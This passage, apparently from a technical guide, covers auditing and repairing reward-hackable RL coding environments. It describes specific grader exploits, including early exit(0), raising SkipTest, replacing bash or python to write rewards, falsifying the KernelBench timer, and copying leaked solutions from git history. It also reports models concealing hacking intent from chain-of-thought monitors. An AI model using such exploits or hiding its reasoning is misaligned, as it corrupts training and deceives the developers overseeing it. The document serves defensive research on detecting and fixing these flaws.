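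But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the suites used different agent scaffolds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visible scoring code. METR also used different methods to detect hacking in the two suites. On RE-Bench, researchers read the runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so METR used another model to pick out runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two hacks, but the monitoring model also found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the model missed. Some of the 43-fold gap could therefore come from the difference in detection methods.

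A developer can avoid these problems by attacking the same tasks twice with the same model and scaffold, first with only what the policy will see and then with the grader's source code added. Attacks with the source code find more flaws, but attacks without it give a better idea of which flaws a policy might come across.

Neither kind of attack measures how many tasks one exploit works on. Each of the 331 hackable tasks could need its own exploit, or a single exploit could work on all of them. Bercovich and colleagues describe the exploits as specific to each task and not to the harness, while Zhong and colleagues say that similar patterns recur across tasks and benchmarks. Both descriptions fit the counts. In 2,243 of the hacks, the model wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and such a program has to fit its own task's tests. But another 428 hacks replaced or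 altered system programs or standard libraries, and hacks of that kind could work the same way on many tasks.

### Replaying an exploit on other tasks

The simplest way to replay an exploit is with a script. The developer saves the exploit's commands, opens a fresh container for another task, runs the commands instead of a model, and has the grader score the result. If the reward is 1, the exploit works on that task.

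Some exploits need small changes, such as a different file path, to work on other tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found leftover copies of the solution in several unrelated sets of tasks. The copy was in the Git history in a SWE-bench task, in a folder of build files in CodeWorld, and in a parallel source directory in FeatureBench. A script written for the SWE-bench task would fail on the other two, although the trick is the same. The developer should therefore also have a model adapt the exploit to each new task, and should record those results separately. A policy in training can adapt an exploit too, so results from the unchanged script may understate the danger.

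Zhong and colleagues tested eight published exploits for Terminal-Bench by having Gemini 3.1 Pro try each one once on each of 77 tasks. All eight tamper with programs or files that the grader later uses.

| Exploit | Attempts that earned reward |
|---|---|
| Leave a process running that overwrites the test script when it appears | 87.3% |
| Replace the bash shell with a program that writes the reward | 78.4% |
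| Make every program load a library that writes the reward | 63.9% |
| Alter pip, so that installing the test runner also corrupts it | 48.1% |
| Alter python, so that it prints false test results | 48.0% |
| Alter uvx, which starts the test runner | 38.7% |
| Alter curl, so that it corrupts a tool during download | 31.9% |
| Replace python3 with a program that writes the reward | 17.1% |

The earlier audit, in which attackers had to find their own exploits, found only 28 of these 77 tasks (36%) hackable. Replaying a single exploit earned reward on more than twice as many. Attacking tasks one at a time can therefore badly underestimate how many tasks a shared flaw affects, because each attack has to rediscover the flaw.

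These percentages are still imperfect measures of reach. A model that reviewed the rewarded attacks judged about 10% of them to be legitimate solutions. The results also depend on which model carries out the exploit. Zeng and colleagues gave published exploits to three models on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Before any repairs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 88.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 23.2%. All three models faced the same graders, so Gemini's low figure mostly reflects trouble carrying out the attack. A fixed script doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to use one wherever the exploit allows it.

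An exploit can also run as planned and earn no reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares several kinds of planted flaw. Reading a planted solution file reliably helped models win, but exploiting planted logical bugs helped in some environments and hardly at all in others. A replay therefore has to record the reward as well as whether the commands ran.

Replays can also locate the flawed part. Suppose an exploit turns up on a task that uses harness version 3 and test script 5. If it also works on tasks that pair harness version 3 with other scripts, but never on tasks that pair script 5 with other harness versions, the flaw is in the harness. A random sample may contain few tasks with these pairings, so the developer should pick them from the inventory.

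### Confirming that a rewarded attempt was a hack

A model told to cheat may still produce a correct solution, especially when the correct solution is short, and this can inflate an audit's count of exploitable tasks. In the first version of Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, from June 2026, 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%) appeared to accept a wrong patch. For the November version, Rajan compared every passing patch with the project's real fix. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the real fix, so the rate fell to 22.4%.

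A text comparison first caught the patches that copied the real fix exactly. For the rest, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the program on both the real fix and the attacker's patch. A task counted as hackable only if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

The result varied widely with the attacker and the criterion:

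| Attacker and criterion | Hackable, of 49 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, patch passes the tests | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, patch also behaves differently from the fix | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, difference appears on an input the bug report describes | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, behaves differently from the fix | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, same criterion, without seeing part of the fix | 32.0% |

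In all but the last row, the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the real fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. When Rajan removed the excerpt, 31% of the passing "exploits" turned out to be the real fix. A different patch isn't always wrong, since many bugs have more than one good repair, and the 8.2% figure is the most cautious estimate that allows for this. On R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result were hackable.

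Nearly all of these flaws are task-specific. One patch set the right options only for the file names that appeared in the test, and another returned the exact bytes that the test expected. These patches would get no reward if replayed as scripts on other tasks. So a pool can have a high share of hackable tasks even if no single exploit works on more than one. An adapted replay might succeed on more tasks, because a policy could hard-code whatever the tests check for any weak test suite whose contents it can see or guess.

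Weak tests can let wrong solutions into training data even without an attacker. Rajan checked 873 solutions that had gone into the training data of an open coding model because they passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix on an input described in the bug report, and a model reviewing the differences classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong.

A strict grader that checks only the output can still miss cheating that produces the right answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a separate program recalculates the expected output outside the container, where the model can't interfere. This catches invented results, such as a report with made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file. But o3 found a file of correct answers that the grader had left in the task folder and copied the answers into its submission. The output was right, so recalculation alone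 would have passed the submission. The benchmark caught the copying because fixed rules also searched the log of commands and file accesses, and scored honesty separately from correctness.

NIST's rule for unclear cases is to count an attempt as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This is the practical standard for task builders because training reinforces accidental shortcuts as readily as deliberate ones.

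Replays with a fixed script need much less checking. A script that only replaces the bash shell can't have repaired a website by accident, so any reward it earns is false.

### A worked example with three exploits

A hypothetical pool has 12,000 tasks in six families of 2,000, and the tasks in each family share a test script. Attacks have revealed three exploits, A, B and C. The developer picks 20 tasks at random from each family and replays each exploit on all 120 sampled tasks.

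| Exploit | Family where it was found | Other five families | Best estimate | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 12,000 tasks | 100% |
| B | 19 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 1,900 tasks | 15.8% |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 1 task | 0.008% |

Exploit A works regardless of the test script, so the developer should look for its cause in something all six families share, such as the harness. Exploit B probably depends on one test script. The task where B failed is worth reading closely, because it may contain a check that would protect the other tasks.

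Twenty replays leave some uncertainty about B. The usual formula for a 95% interval would put its success rate between 85% and 105%, which makes no sense. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.95, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The result is 76.4% to 99.1%, or roughly 1,530 to 1,980 of the family's 2,000 tasks. The low end is 12.7% of the whole pool.

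Where every replay failed, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. If an exploit works on a share p of the tasks, n random replays all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

B's 100 failures in the other families give a limit of 3.0%, so B might still work on up to about 295 of those 10,000 tasks. The same calculation for A's 120 successes shows that A works on at least 97.5% of the pool, or about 11,700 tasks.

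The result for C is the least certain. C failed in all 20 replays in its own family, but it could still work on up to 13.9% of that family, or about 280 tasks. If C looks like a trick that could recur, running 200 replays there instead of 20 would lower the limit to about 30 tasks, provided they all failed.

The 360 replays would take under four hours on one machine, not counting the time to start the containers. This estimate assumes 36 seconds per replay, based on the OpenHands run described at the start, where grading took about 4% of a 15-minute rollout.

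The order of repair is then A, B, C. Expected damage depends on both how many tasks an exploit reaches and how easy it is to discover, so B could belong first if it is much easier to discover than A. Neither these attacks nor BenchJack's audit gives an estimate of the discovery rate, but the developer can measure reach. Reach is therefore the better basis for the ranking, unless A and B reach similar numbers of tasks.

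### Why 300 clean tasks can count as ten

Suppose another developer attacks 300 tasks, 30 from each of ten families, and finds no exploits. If the 300 checks were independent, the upper limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), and the developer could say with 95% confidence that this attacker can hack at most 1% of the builder's tasks.

If flaws affect whole families, the other 29 tasks in each family repeat the first check. There are only ten independent results, and the limit becomes

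1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten clean families in a row would not be very surprising even if about a quarter of this builder's families were flawed, so up to about a quarter of the next ones could be. This assumes that the builder makes the next families the same way as the first ten. With a new generating model or a new group of authors, the ten clean families would be even less informative about the next ones.

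| Clean families in a row | Upper limit on the share of flawed families |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Real flaws often affect only some of the tasks in a family. If the correlation between tasks in the same family is 0.1, the effective number of tasks is 77, and the limit is about 4%.

The 26% applies to families that the developer hasn't tested. For the ten in hand, the attacks have already checked for a family-wide flaw, and extra tasks from the same family serve a different purpose: they give the attacker more chances, and they catch flaws that affect only some of the family. If a flaw affects a share f of the family and an attack on an affected task succeeds with probability a, then k attacks on different tasks find it with probability

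1 − (1 − f × a)ᵏ

When a is 0.3, ten attacks have a 97% chance of finding a flaw that affects the whole family, but only a 26% chance of finding one that affects a tenth of it. Raising that second chance to about 95% takes around 100 attacks. These figures are optimistic, because an attacker that overlooks a trick on one task will often overlook it on the next. With a fixed budget, a developer should first run around ten attacks on every family, then use the rest on the largest families, where a partial flaw affects the most tasks.

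Published samples tend to be lopsided in this way. SETA, which generates its tasks automatically, supplies 1,376 of the 1,860 tasks in the terminal audit, so the overall rate mostly reflects SETA's tasks. Rajan's 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, astropy and django. Their rates are almost identical, at 5 of 22 and 6 of 27. This fits the view that these flaws arise task by task, but two repositories are too few to say much about the other ten.

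Since each task belongs to several families, a sample balanced by test script may still miss a base image. Every harness version, image, grader template and major source should appear in the sample several times, which is easy to check against the inventory.

### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result depends on how strong the attacker is. Rajan's rate more than doubled when Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the attacker, and the policy also becomes a stronger attacker during training.

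It also depends on what the attacker can see and how long it searches. KernelBench tests the writing of fast programs for graphics processors, and its reward is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. Zhong and colleagues describe an attacker that could read the grader's source code and slowed down the reference program instead of writing a faster one. The grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the source code, no attacker found this exploit. By the formula above, 49 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.9% per attempt, and a long training run can find exploits far rarer than that. The exploit would also reach many tasks, since all 100 of the benchmark's level-1 tasks use the same grader.

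Some flaws are easier to find without an attacker. Rajan had an agent attack Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks require scientific results such as fitted parameters. The agent passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and damaged them, for example by rescaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling the rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the rest of the answer was missing. The attacking agent had scored zero on four of those five tasks. Damaging correct outputs requires no language model, and for graders that compare numbers, this test belongs with the trivial agents at the start of the procedure.

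Thaman found that models that almost never exploited standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Many pipelines make their tasks harder as the policy improves, so an audit of the first batch may not hold for later batches, even with the same graders.

Replays can't reveal an exploit that works by changing something several rollouts share, like the altered grader process in AgentBench, because each replay starts in a fresh container. To test for this kind of exploit, the developer has to run it once and then send honest but wrong submissions to the same grader process. If any of them earns reward, the exploit has affected the grading of other submissions.

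A developer can check how reliable a clean result is by planting flaws and counting how many the attackers find. If they find only 6 of 20, their failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all 20 would make the developer more confident about flaws of those kinds, but not about kinds that nobody thought to plant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also plants flaws, but to measure how often models cheat. It adds two standard flaws, a hidden solution and readable tests, to 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both are generic enough to add to many environments.

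## Recognising a shared exploit during training

Tests before training miss some exploits, so the developer also has to look for them during training. OpenAI has published the best-documented case, a run in which two exploits came to affect nearly every task.

### Two exploits in one OpenAI run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the training of a reasoning model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. In each programming task, it had to add a feature to a code repository so that all the tests passed.

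The first exploit was the command exit(0), which ends a program. A bug let the model use it to end the test run early. By convention, an exit code of zero means success, which is probably why the harness counted the unfinished run as a pass.

The second exploit used SkipTest, an exception in Python's test tools for skipping tests that don't apply, such as those that need a different operating system. The model raised it from ordinary functions outside the testing framework, so the tests were skipped instead of failing.

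Neither exploit depended on what the task asked for, so both could spread from task to task. On a chart, that spread looks sudden. If each update makes an exploit 1.5 times as common, it takes about 17 updates to go from 1 rollout in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and the line still looks flat at that point. Ten more updates take it past half of all rollouts.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the team manually fixed the bugs that allowed each exploit after noticing it. The hacking rate then fell sharply, because a single fix removed the exploit's reward on every affected task. Rollouts that still used the exploit scored worse than legitimate ones, so training made the exploit less likely.

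A model may take longer to stop using a repaired exploit if it uses the exploit in almost every rollout. When all eight rollouts in a group use the exploit, they all fail, and the model learns nothing from the group. If rollouts are independent, this happens in 0.4% of groups when half of all rollouts use the exploit, but in 43% when nine-tenths do.

### What the monitors caught

During the run, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the model for signs that it was cheating on the tests. They compared a version of the monitor that read only the model's actions and final output with one that also read the model's written reasoning.

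To measure how well a monitor works, a developer has to know which rollouts contain an exploit, and that is usually hard to establish. These two exploits left recognizable text in the code, so a text search could find them afterwards. Developers could judge the monitors against the results, but the search could not replace the monitors, because nobody knew what to search for until someone had noticed the exploit.

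| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of exploit-containing rollouts that the monitor flagged. Precision is the share of flagged rollouts that contained one of these two exploits. The precision figures are probably too low, because rollouts correctly flagged for other exploits counted as false alarms. The lower precision of the monitor with access to reasoning therefore doesn't show that it made more mistakes.

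Precision also depends on how common the exploit is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts. If half of all rollouts use an exploit, 99% of its flags are correct. If one in 1,000 does, only about 9% of its flags are correct. A monitor that works well once an exploit is widespread can therefore produce mostly false alarms when the exploit is just starting to spread.

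Reading the model's reasoning helped detect cheating because the model often stated its plan, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". Training can easily remove this advantage. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model with a reward that also required it not to trigger a monitor of its reasoning. The model cheated less than before but still often, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. They recommend against training on reasoning in this way.

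Using the monitor's flags only to decide which bugs to fix still applies a little of the same pressure, because exploits the monitor misses continue to earn reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect, but the possibility is a reason to watch for signs that don't depend on what the model writes about its intentions.

### Exploits that stayed on a few tasks

The monitor also flagged smaller bursts of cheating, which often came from exploits of particular tasks:

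- writing empty placeholder functions where the tests covered little
- changing a library that the tests relied on, which got around the ban on editing the tests themselves
- decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution
- creating a local copy of a whole library, such as pandas, to replace its checking functions
- reading the expected values out of the test files while the tests ran

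Baker and colleagues call these exploits problem-specific, but some may have had a cause shared by several tasks. If one preparation script failed to delete the compiled solution files, every task it prepared would have the same leak. A small burst shows only where the policy has used an exploit so far, so finding out how much further it could spread requires replays on other tasks.

### How far a small sample goes

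Baker and colleagues argue that people can often catch a widespread exploit without elaborate monitoring, because even a small sample of rollouts will contain it. Their own experience mostly supports this. They noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but the researchers think people would have found them soon after.

The calculation used earlier for replays also gives the number of rollouts that someone would have to read:

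| Share of rollouts using the exploit | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Whether a reader notices an exploit depends on the share of rollouts that use it now, which can be far lower than the share of tasks it could work on. Someone who reads 30 rollouts a day is very unlikely to see an exploit that could work on every task but appears in only one rollout in 10,000. They will probably notice it once it appears in about 10% of rollouts. In the earlier example, where that share grows by half with each update, the exploit would then be about four updates from appearing in more than half of all rollouts.

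The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises an exploit on sight. *BenchShield* (2026) tested this by giving a language model the task description, the transcript and the result, but not the grader's code or any record of how the reward was produced. The model classified 36% of transcripts correctly, which is worse than random guessing. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the real exploits and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate attempts.

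If a reader catches 35% of exploits, the sample needed to find one that occurs at a 1% rate grows from 299 to 855. Even that is optimistic, because a reader who misunderstands an exploit once will usually misunderstand it every time. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a rollout in which a model looked up the fix in the version history. Opus called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that described it.

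So the argument holds for exploits that are both common and blatant, like the two at OpenAI. To recognise other exploits, the developer needs signs in the training run's statistics.

### Reward that rises in many families at once

Average reward goes up whether the policy learns a skill or an exploit, but plotting reward separately for each family can help tell the two apart. If reward jumps on all tasks that use one test script, whatever their subject, and stays flat on tasks with other scripts, the script is the likely cause. If the policy had become better at debugging, reward would have risen on both sets of tasks. The developer can group the same rollouts by each column of the inventory and look for the column that gives the sharpest split in reward.

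A flaw in a harness that every task uses raises pass rates everywhere at once, which a real improvement could also do. Comparing easy and hard tasks helps distinguish the two, because an exploit adds most where the policy used to fail. If 40% of rollouts use the exploit, tasks that the policy used to pass 5% of the time rise to 43%, while tasks that it passed 90% of the time rise only to 94%. A new skill would not usually help most on the hardest tasks. If pass rates on previously near-impossible tasks start to catch up with the rest within a few updates, someone should read the newly passing rollouts.

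### A widening gap to a strict grader

A more direct check is to grade some of the rewarded rollouts again with a strict grader. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did this throughout training. They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The reward came mainly from a lenient grader that ran the submission under pytest, which three exploits could fool:

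| Exploit | Why the lenient grader accepted it | Why the strict grader did not |
|---|---|---|
| End the test process with a success code | No failure had been recorded yet | The program returned no answer |
| Return an object that claims to equal anything | Every comparison came out true | It compared the answers as text |
| Add a file that changes pytest's reports | Pytest loaded the file automatically | It didn't use pytest |

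The strict grader called the submitted function directly, in a separate process, on the same test inputs. It never influenced the reward, so training did not reward the models for exploiting its weaknesses.

In one set of runs, the prompt described the three exploits. The lenient pass rate rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost every rewarded solution was incorrect. Prompts that forbade the exploits delayed the hacking and reduced it somewhat. In another set of runs, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment. The lenient pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models, though anyone watching only the reward would have thought the models were learning to program.

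The strict grader missed some cheating because it used the same test inputs as the other grader. Programs with the expected answers written into them passed both graders, and they made up most of the Qwen models' passes under the strict grader. A strict grader should therefore include some test inputs that the other grader doesn't use.

A gap between the lenient and strict graders' results can also appear without any cheating. In a similar experiment, described in *Investigating reward hacking* by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, many of the disagreements came from ordinary bugs that the lenient grader's thin tests missed. Hu and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack only if it passed the lenient grader, failed the strict one, and contained the code for a known exploit. They checked 400 of these by hand, and all were hacks. They didn't check the rollouts that the rule excluded, so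 the check can't show how many hacks the rule missed.

Honest bugs also contribute to the gap, so a change in the gap is more informative than its size. Suppose the strict grader normally rejects 2% of rewarded rollouts. In a sample of 400, that is about 8 rejections, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the next sample has 20, the increase is more than four standard deviations, even though only 5% of the rewarded rollouts were rejected. If grading is as cheap as in the OpenHands run described at the start, a developer could repeat this check many times a day.

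Hu and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning was much less revealing than at OpenAI. In the runs with synthetic documents, the Qwen models' reasoning hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of their hacks. For Llama and Gemma, the figure was nearly 100%. The results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's better monitor also read the models' actions, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed most of the Llama and Gemma hacks.

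### Near-identical actions on unrelated tasks

An exploit of a shared part tends to look the same in every environment that contains the part. A policy is unlikely to write the same line of code while repairing a website and while converting a spreadsheet, unless the line acts on something both tasks share. The simplest check is to count how many repositories each command or line of new code appears in, and compare the counts with those from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Harmless habits such as listing files will have the highest counts, but these will change little over time.

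Exact matching fails when the policy adapts the exploit to each task. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan built, works with the purpose of an action instead. It has four main steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar lists.
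3. The software places all the actions on a two-dimensional map.
4. For each group of rollouts, it calculates how crowded each part of the map is and subtracts the average for the other groups.

A person then reads a few actions from the areas where one group stands out. The groups can be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks.

The tool led to the discovery of a previously unknown leak in Commit0, a benchmark in which models rewrite code removed from a library. The version history still contained the original code. After the maintainers removed it from the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks, so 12.5 points may represent two tasks. MiniMax-M2.5's average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Another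 warning sign is rollouts that suddenly become much shorter while reward rises, as in the run where responses shrank to "Solution".

In three tests, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed exploit after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when reading actions at random. In the third test, on IQuest-Coder-V1's rollouts, only 79 of 4,006 actions looked at the version history. Without the summaries, finding that exploit took 31 actions instead of 3, probably because actions then cluster by project. The researchers themselves did the reviewing in the case studies, and someone less familiar with exploits might need longer.

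Comparing families at the same point in training won't reveal an exploit that is equally common in all of them, as happens when a harness flaw has spread through the whole pool. The developer can instead compare the current policy with an earlier checkpoint, if someone saved one from before the exploit spread.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found a similar pattern when language models compared transcripts. They built 517 transcripts, 249 of them without hacks, and asked models to identify the hacks. On a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in batches. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no hack-free transcripts when it read them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. It gained the most from batches of ten.

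All the models identified the type of hack better when 90% of the transcripts in a batch were honest than when 25% were. A batch should therefore be easier to judge when a hack has just begun to spread than when it is most common. But Claude wrote these transcripts on request, and hacks from a real training run may be easier or harder to spot.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compares rollouts by how training on each one would change the model. Software sorts the rollouts into two clusters, and an expert reads a few from each to decide which cluster contains the hacking. This could group together exploits that look different on the surface. However, the software always produces two clusters, even when no rollout contains an exploit, so the expert has to be willing to conclude that neither cluster contains hacking.

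After recognizing an exploit, the developer needs to know when it began, since every later checkpoint may have learned from it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three cases in which an auditing agent succeeded by finding a checkpoint before the change and one after, then repeatedly narrowing the interval between them. Halving the interval each time would take only six checks for 64 checkpoints. In a fourth case, the agent looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can reveal that hacking exists but not when it started. The successful cases mostly involved repeated words or templates, and subtler exploits may be harder to date.

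### When exploits fail to spread

Models don't always learn to exploit a flaw that many tasks share. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own vulnerable grader, and one secure grader checked the results. The problem descriptions contained hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all. In one example run, the gap between the graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and unintentional bugs caused much of that gap.

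If the types were equally common, each exploit would have had a reach of about 4%, whereas OpenAI's two worked almost everywhere. The slow learning therefore fits the dilution argument. But EleutherAI did not vary the reach while holding the model fixed, and it suspects the model family instead. To test this, it trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tried them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

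Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolates the effect of starting frequency. Prime Intellect, a company that runs training for other developers, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The hidden reward applied to every response. Six runs used six different words:

| Rewarded word | Responses containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
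|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner. The three lowest starting rates correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 samples, so the order among the rarest words could partly be luck.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The results support this only for behavior that appears at least occasionally during the run. At 128 responses per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 responses. "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times even without any reward, but an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses would probably not have appeared, though it would have in a run as long as Reflection AI's.

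The difficulty of the honest task also affected the speed. In another experiment, the model had to follow writing rules, and the hidden word was "silver".

| What the honest reward required | How the honest reward behaved | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule at once | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Passing only the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
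| Passing any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| The average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| The average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest where honest work could not improve the reward, so in a real pool, the families most worth monitoring are those in which the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the takeover. This peak gives no early warning because Prime Intellect dates the takeover from when the word appears in more than half of responses. For a behavior that occurs in a share x of responses, the variance is x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one-half. The rise toward the peak was more useful. "Silver" went from almost no responses to about half of them in roughly 20 steps, so a developer who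 checks only every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

The first uses of an exploit may also look innocent. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the model used exploits of types not in those examples about twice in 10,000 attempts. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to an exploit contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and by checkpoint 44 that share had dropped to 16.7%. The early exploits seemed accidental and the later ones deliberate. If reinforcement learning follows the same course, a monitor that looks for stated intentions will perform worst at the start. OpenAI's 95% recall figure covers the whole run, and most of the exploits counted presumably came from the two peaks.

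EleutherAI also tried to predict which exploits would emerge. It gave the model the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit, measured how often the model went on to exploit the grader, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, but their trend perfectly separated the 6 cases with an emergent exploit from the 10 without one. EleutherAI considers the test too easy because most of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits.

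### Wider misbehavior after a model learns to hack

A model that learns an exploit may also misbehave outside the tasks where it learned it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack in its production environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Anthropic did not release the environments or the models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open ones at the UK AI Security Institute in early 2026, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, programming-contest problems, and the three exploits that Hu and colleagues later studied.

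The models learned to hack in most of the runs, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. Among models that knew the exploits only from synthetic documents, the average misalignment rate across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of this. The worst model failed it 65% of the time but failed three other tests only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. One model became slightly more misaligned even when the same training offered no exploits, so some of the misbehavior had other causes.

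Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone, although all three exploits worked on every task. Both learned when the prompt also described the exploits. It was therefore not enough for an exploit to work everywhere; the models also needed a reasonable chance of trying it.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that three fixed exploits may be too easy to memorize, and that a model forced to learn a broader habit of hacking might misbehave more widely. If so, an exploit that works everywhere could damage a model's general behavior less than a varied set of flaws would, even though it corrupts more of the training. No experiment has yet separated these effects.

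They also noticed that some models reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This happened more often in runs that penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common way to keep training stable. The penalty can't be the only cause, because Hu and colleagues found the same mismatch in runs without one.

A learned exploit can also spread to models that never trained on the flawed tasks. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten submissions from a model that had learned the exploit, as reference material for new problems. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the exploit in 84.9% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

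## Repairing a shared flaw across all tasks

When OpenAI fixed the early-exit bug, a single change ended the exploit on every affected task. A repair to a shared component reaches every task that the flaw did, but so does any mistake in the repair. A patch may also block one exploit but leave another open in the same grader.

### A falsified timer on 100 tasks

The 100 level-1 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for fast GPU programs, share one grader. It compiles the submitted program, compares the output with that of a reference program, and rewards the speed-up.

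Zhong and colleagues describe how a submission can falsify the timer. The grader reads the clock through an ordinary Python function, which the submission can replace with one that always returns zero. The grader then reports an infinite speed-up, however slow the program is. The trick doesn't depend on what the program has to calculate, so it works on all 100 tasks.

Other benchmarks of this kind have had the same problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that 134 submissions (3.3% of the total) replaced timing functions or similar code. Another 67 saved a correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during timing.

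A developer could repair the timer by checking that the clock function is still the original, but this stops only one trick. A broader repair puts the measurement where the submission can't alter it, as *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does by running its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes. Either way, the developer has to apply the repair to all 100 tasks without breaking any of them.

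### The hacker-fixer loop

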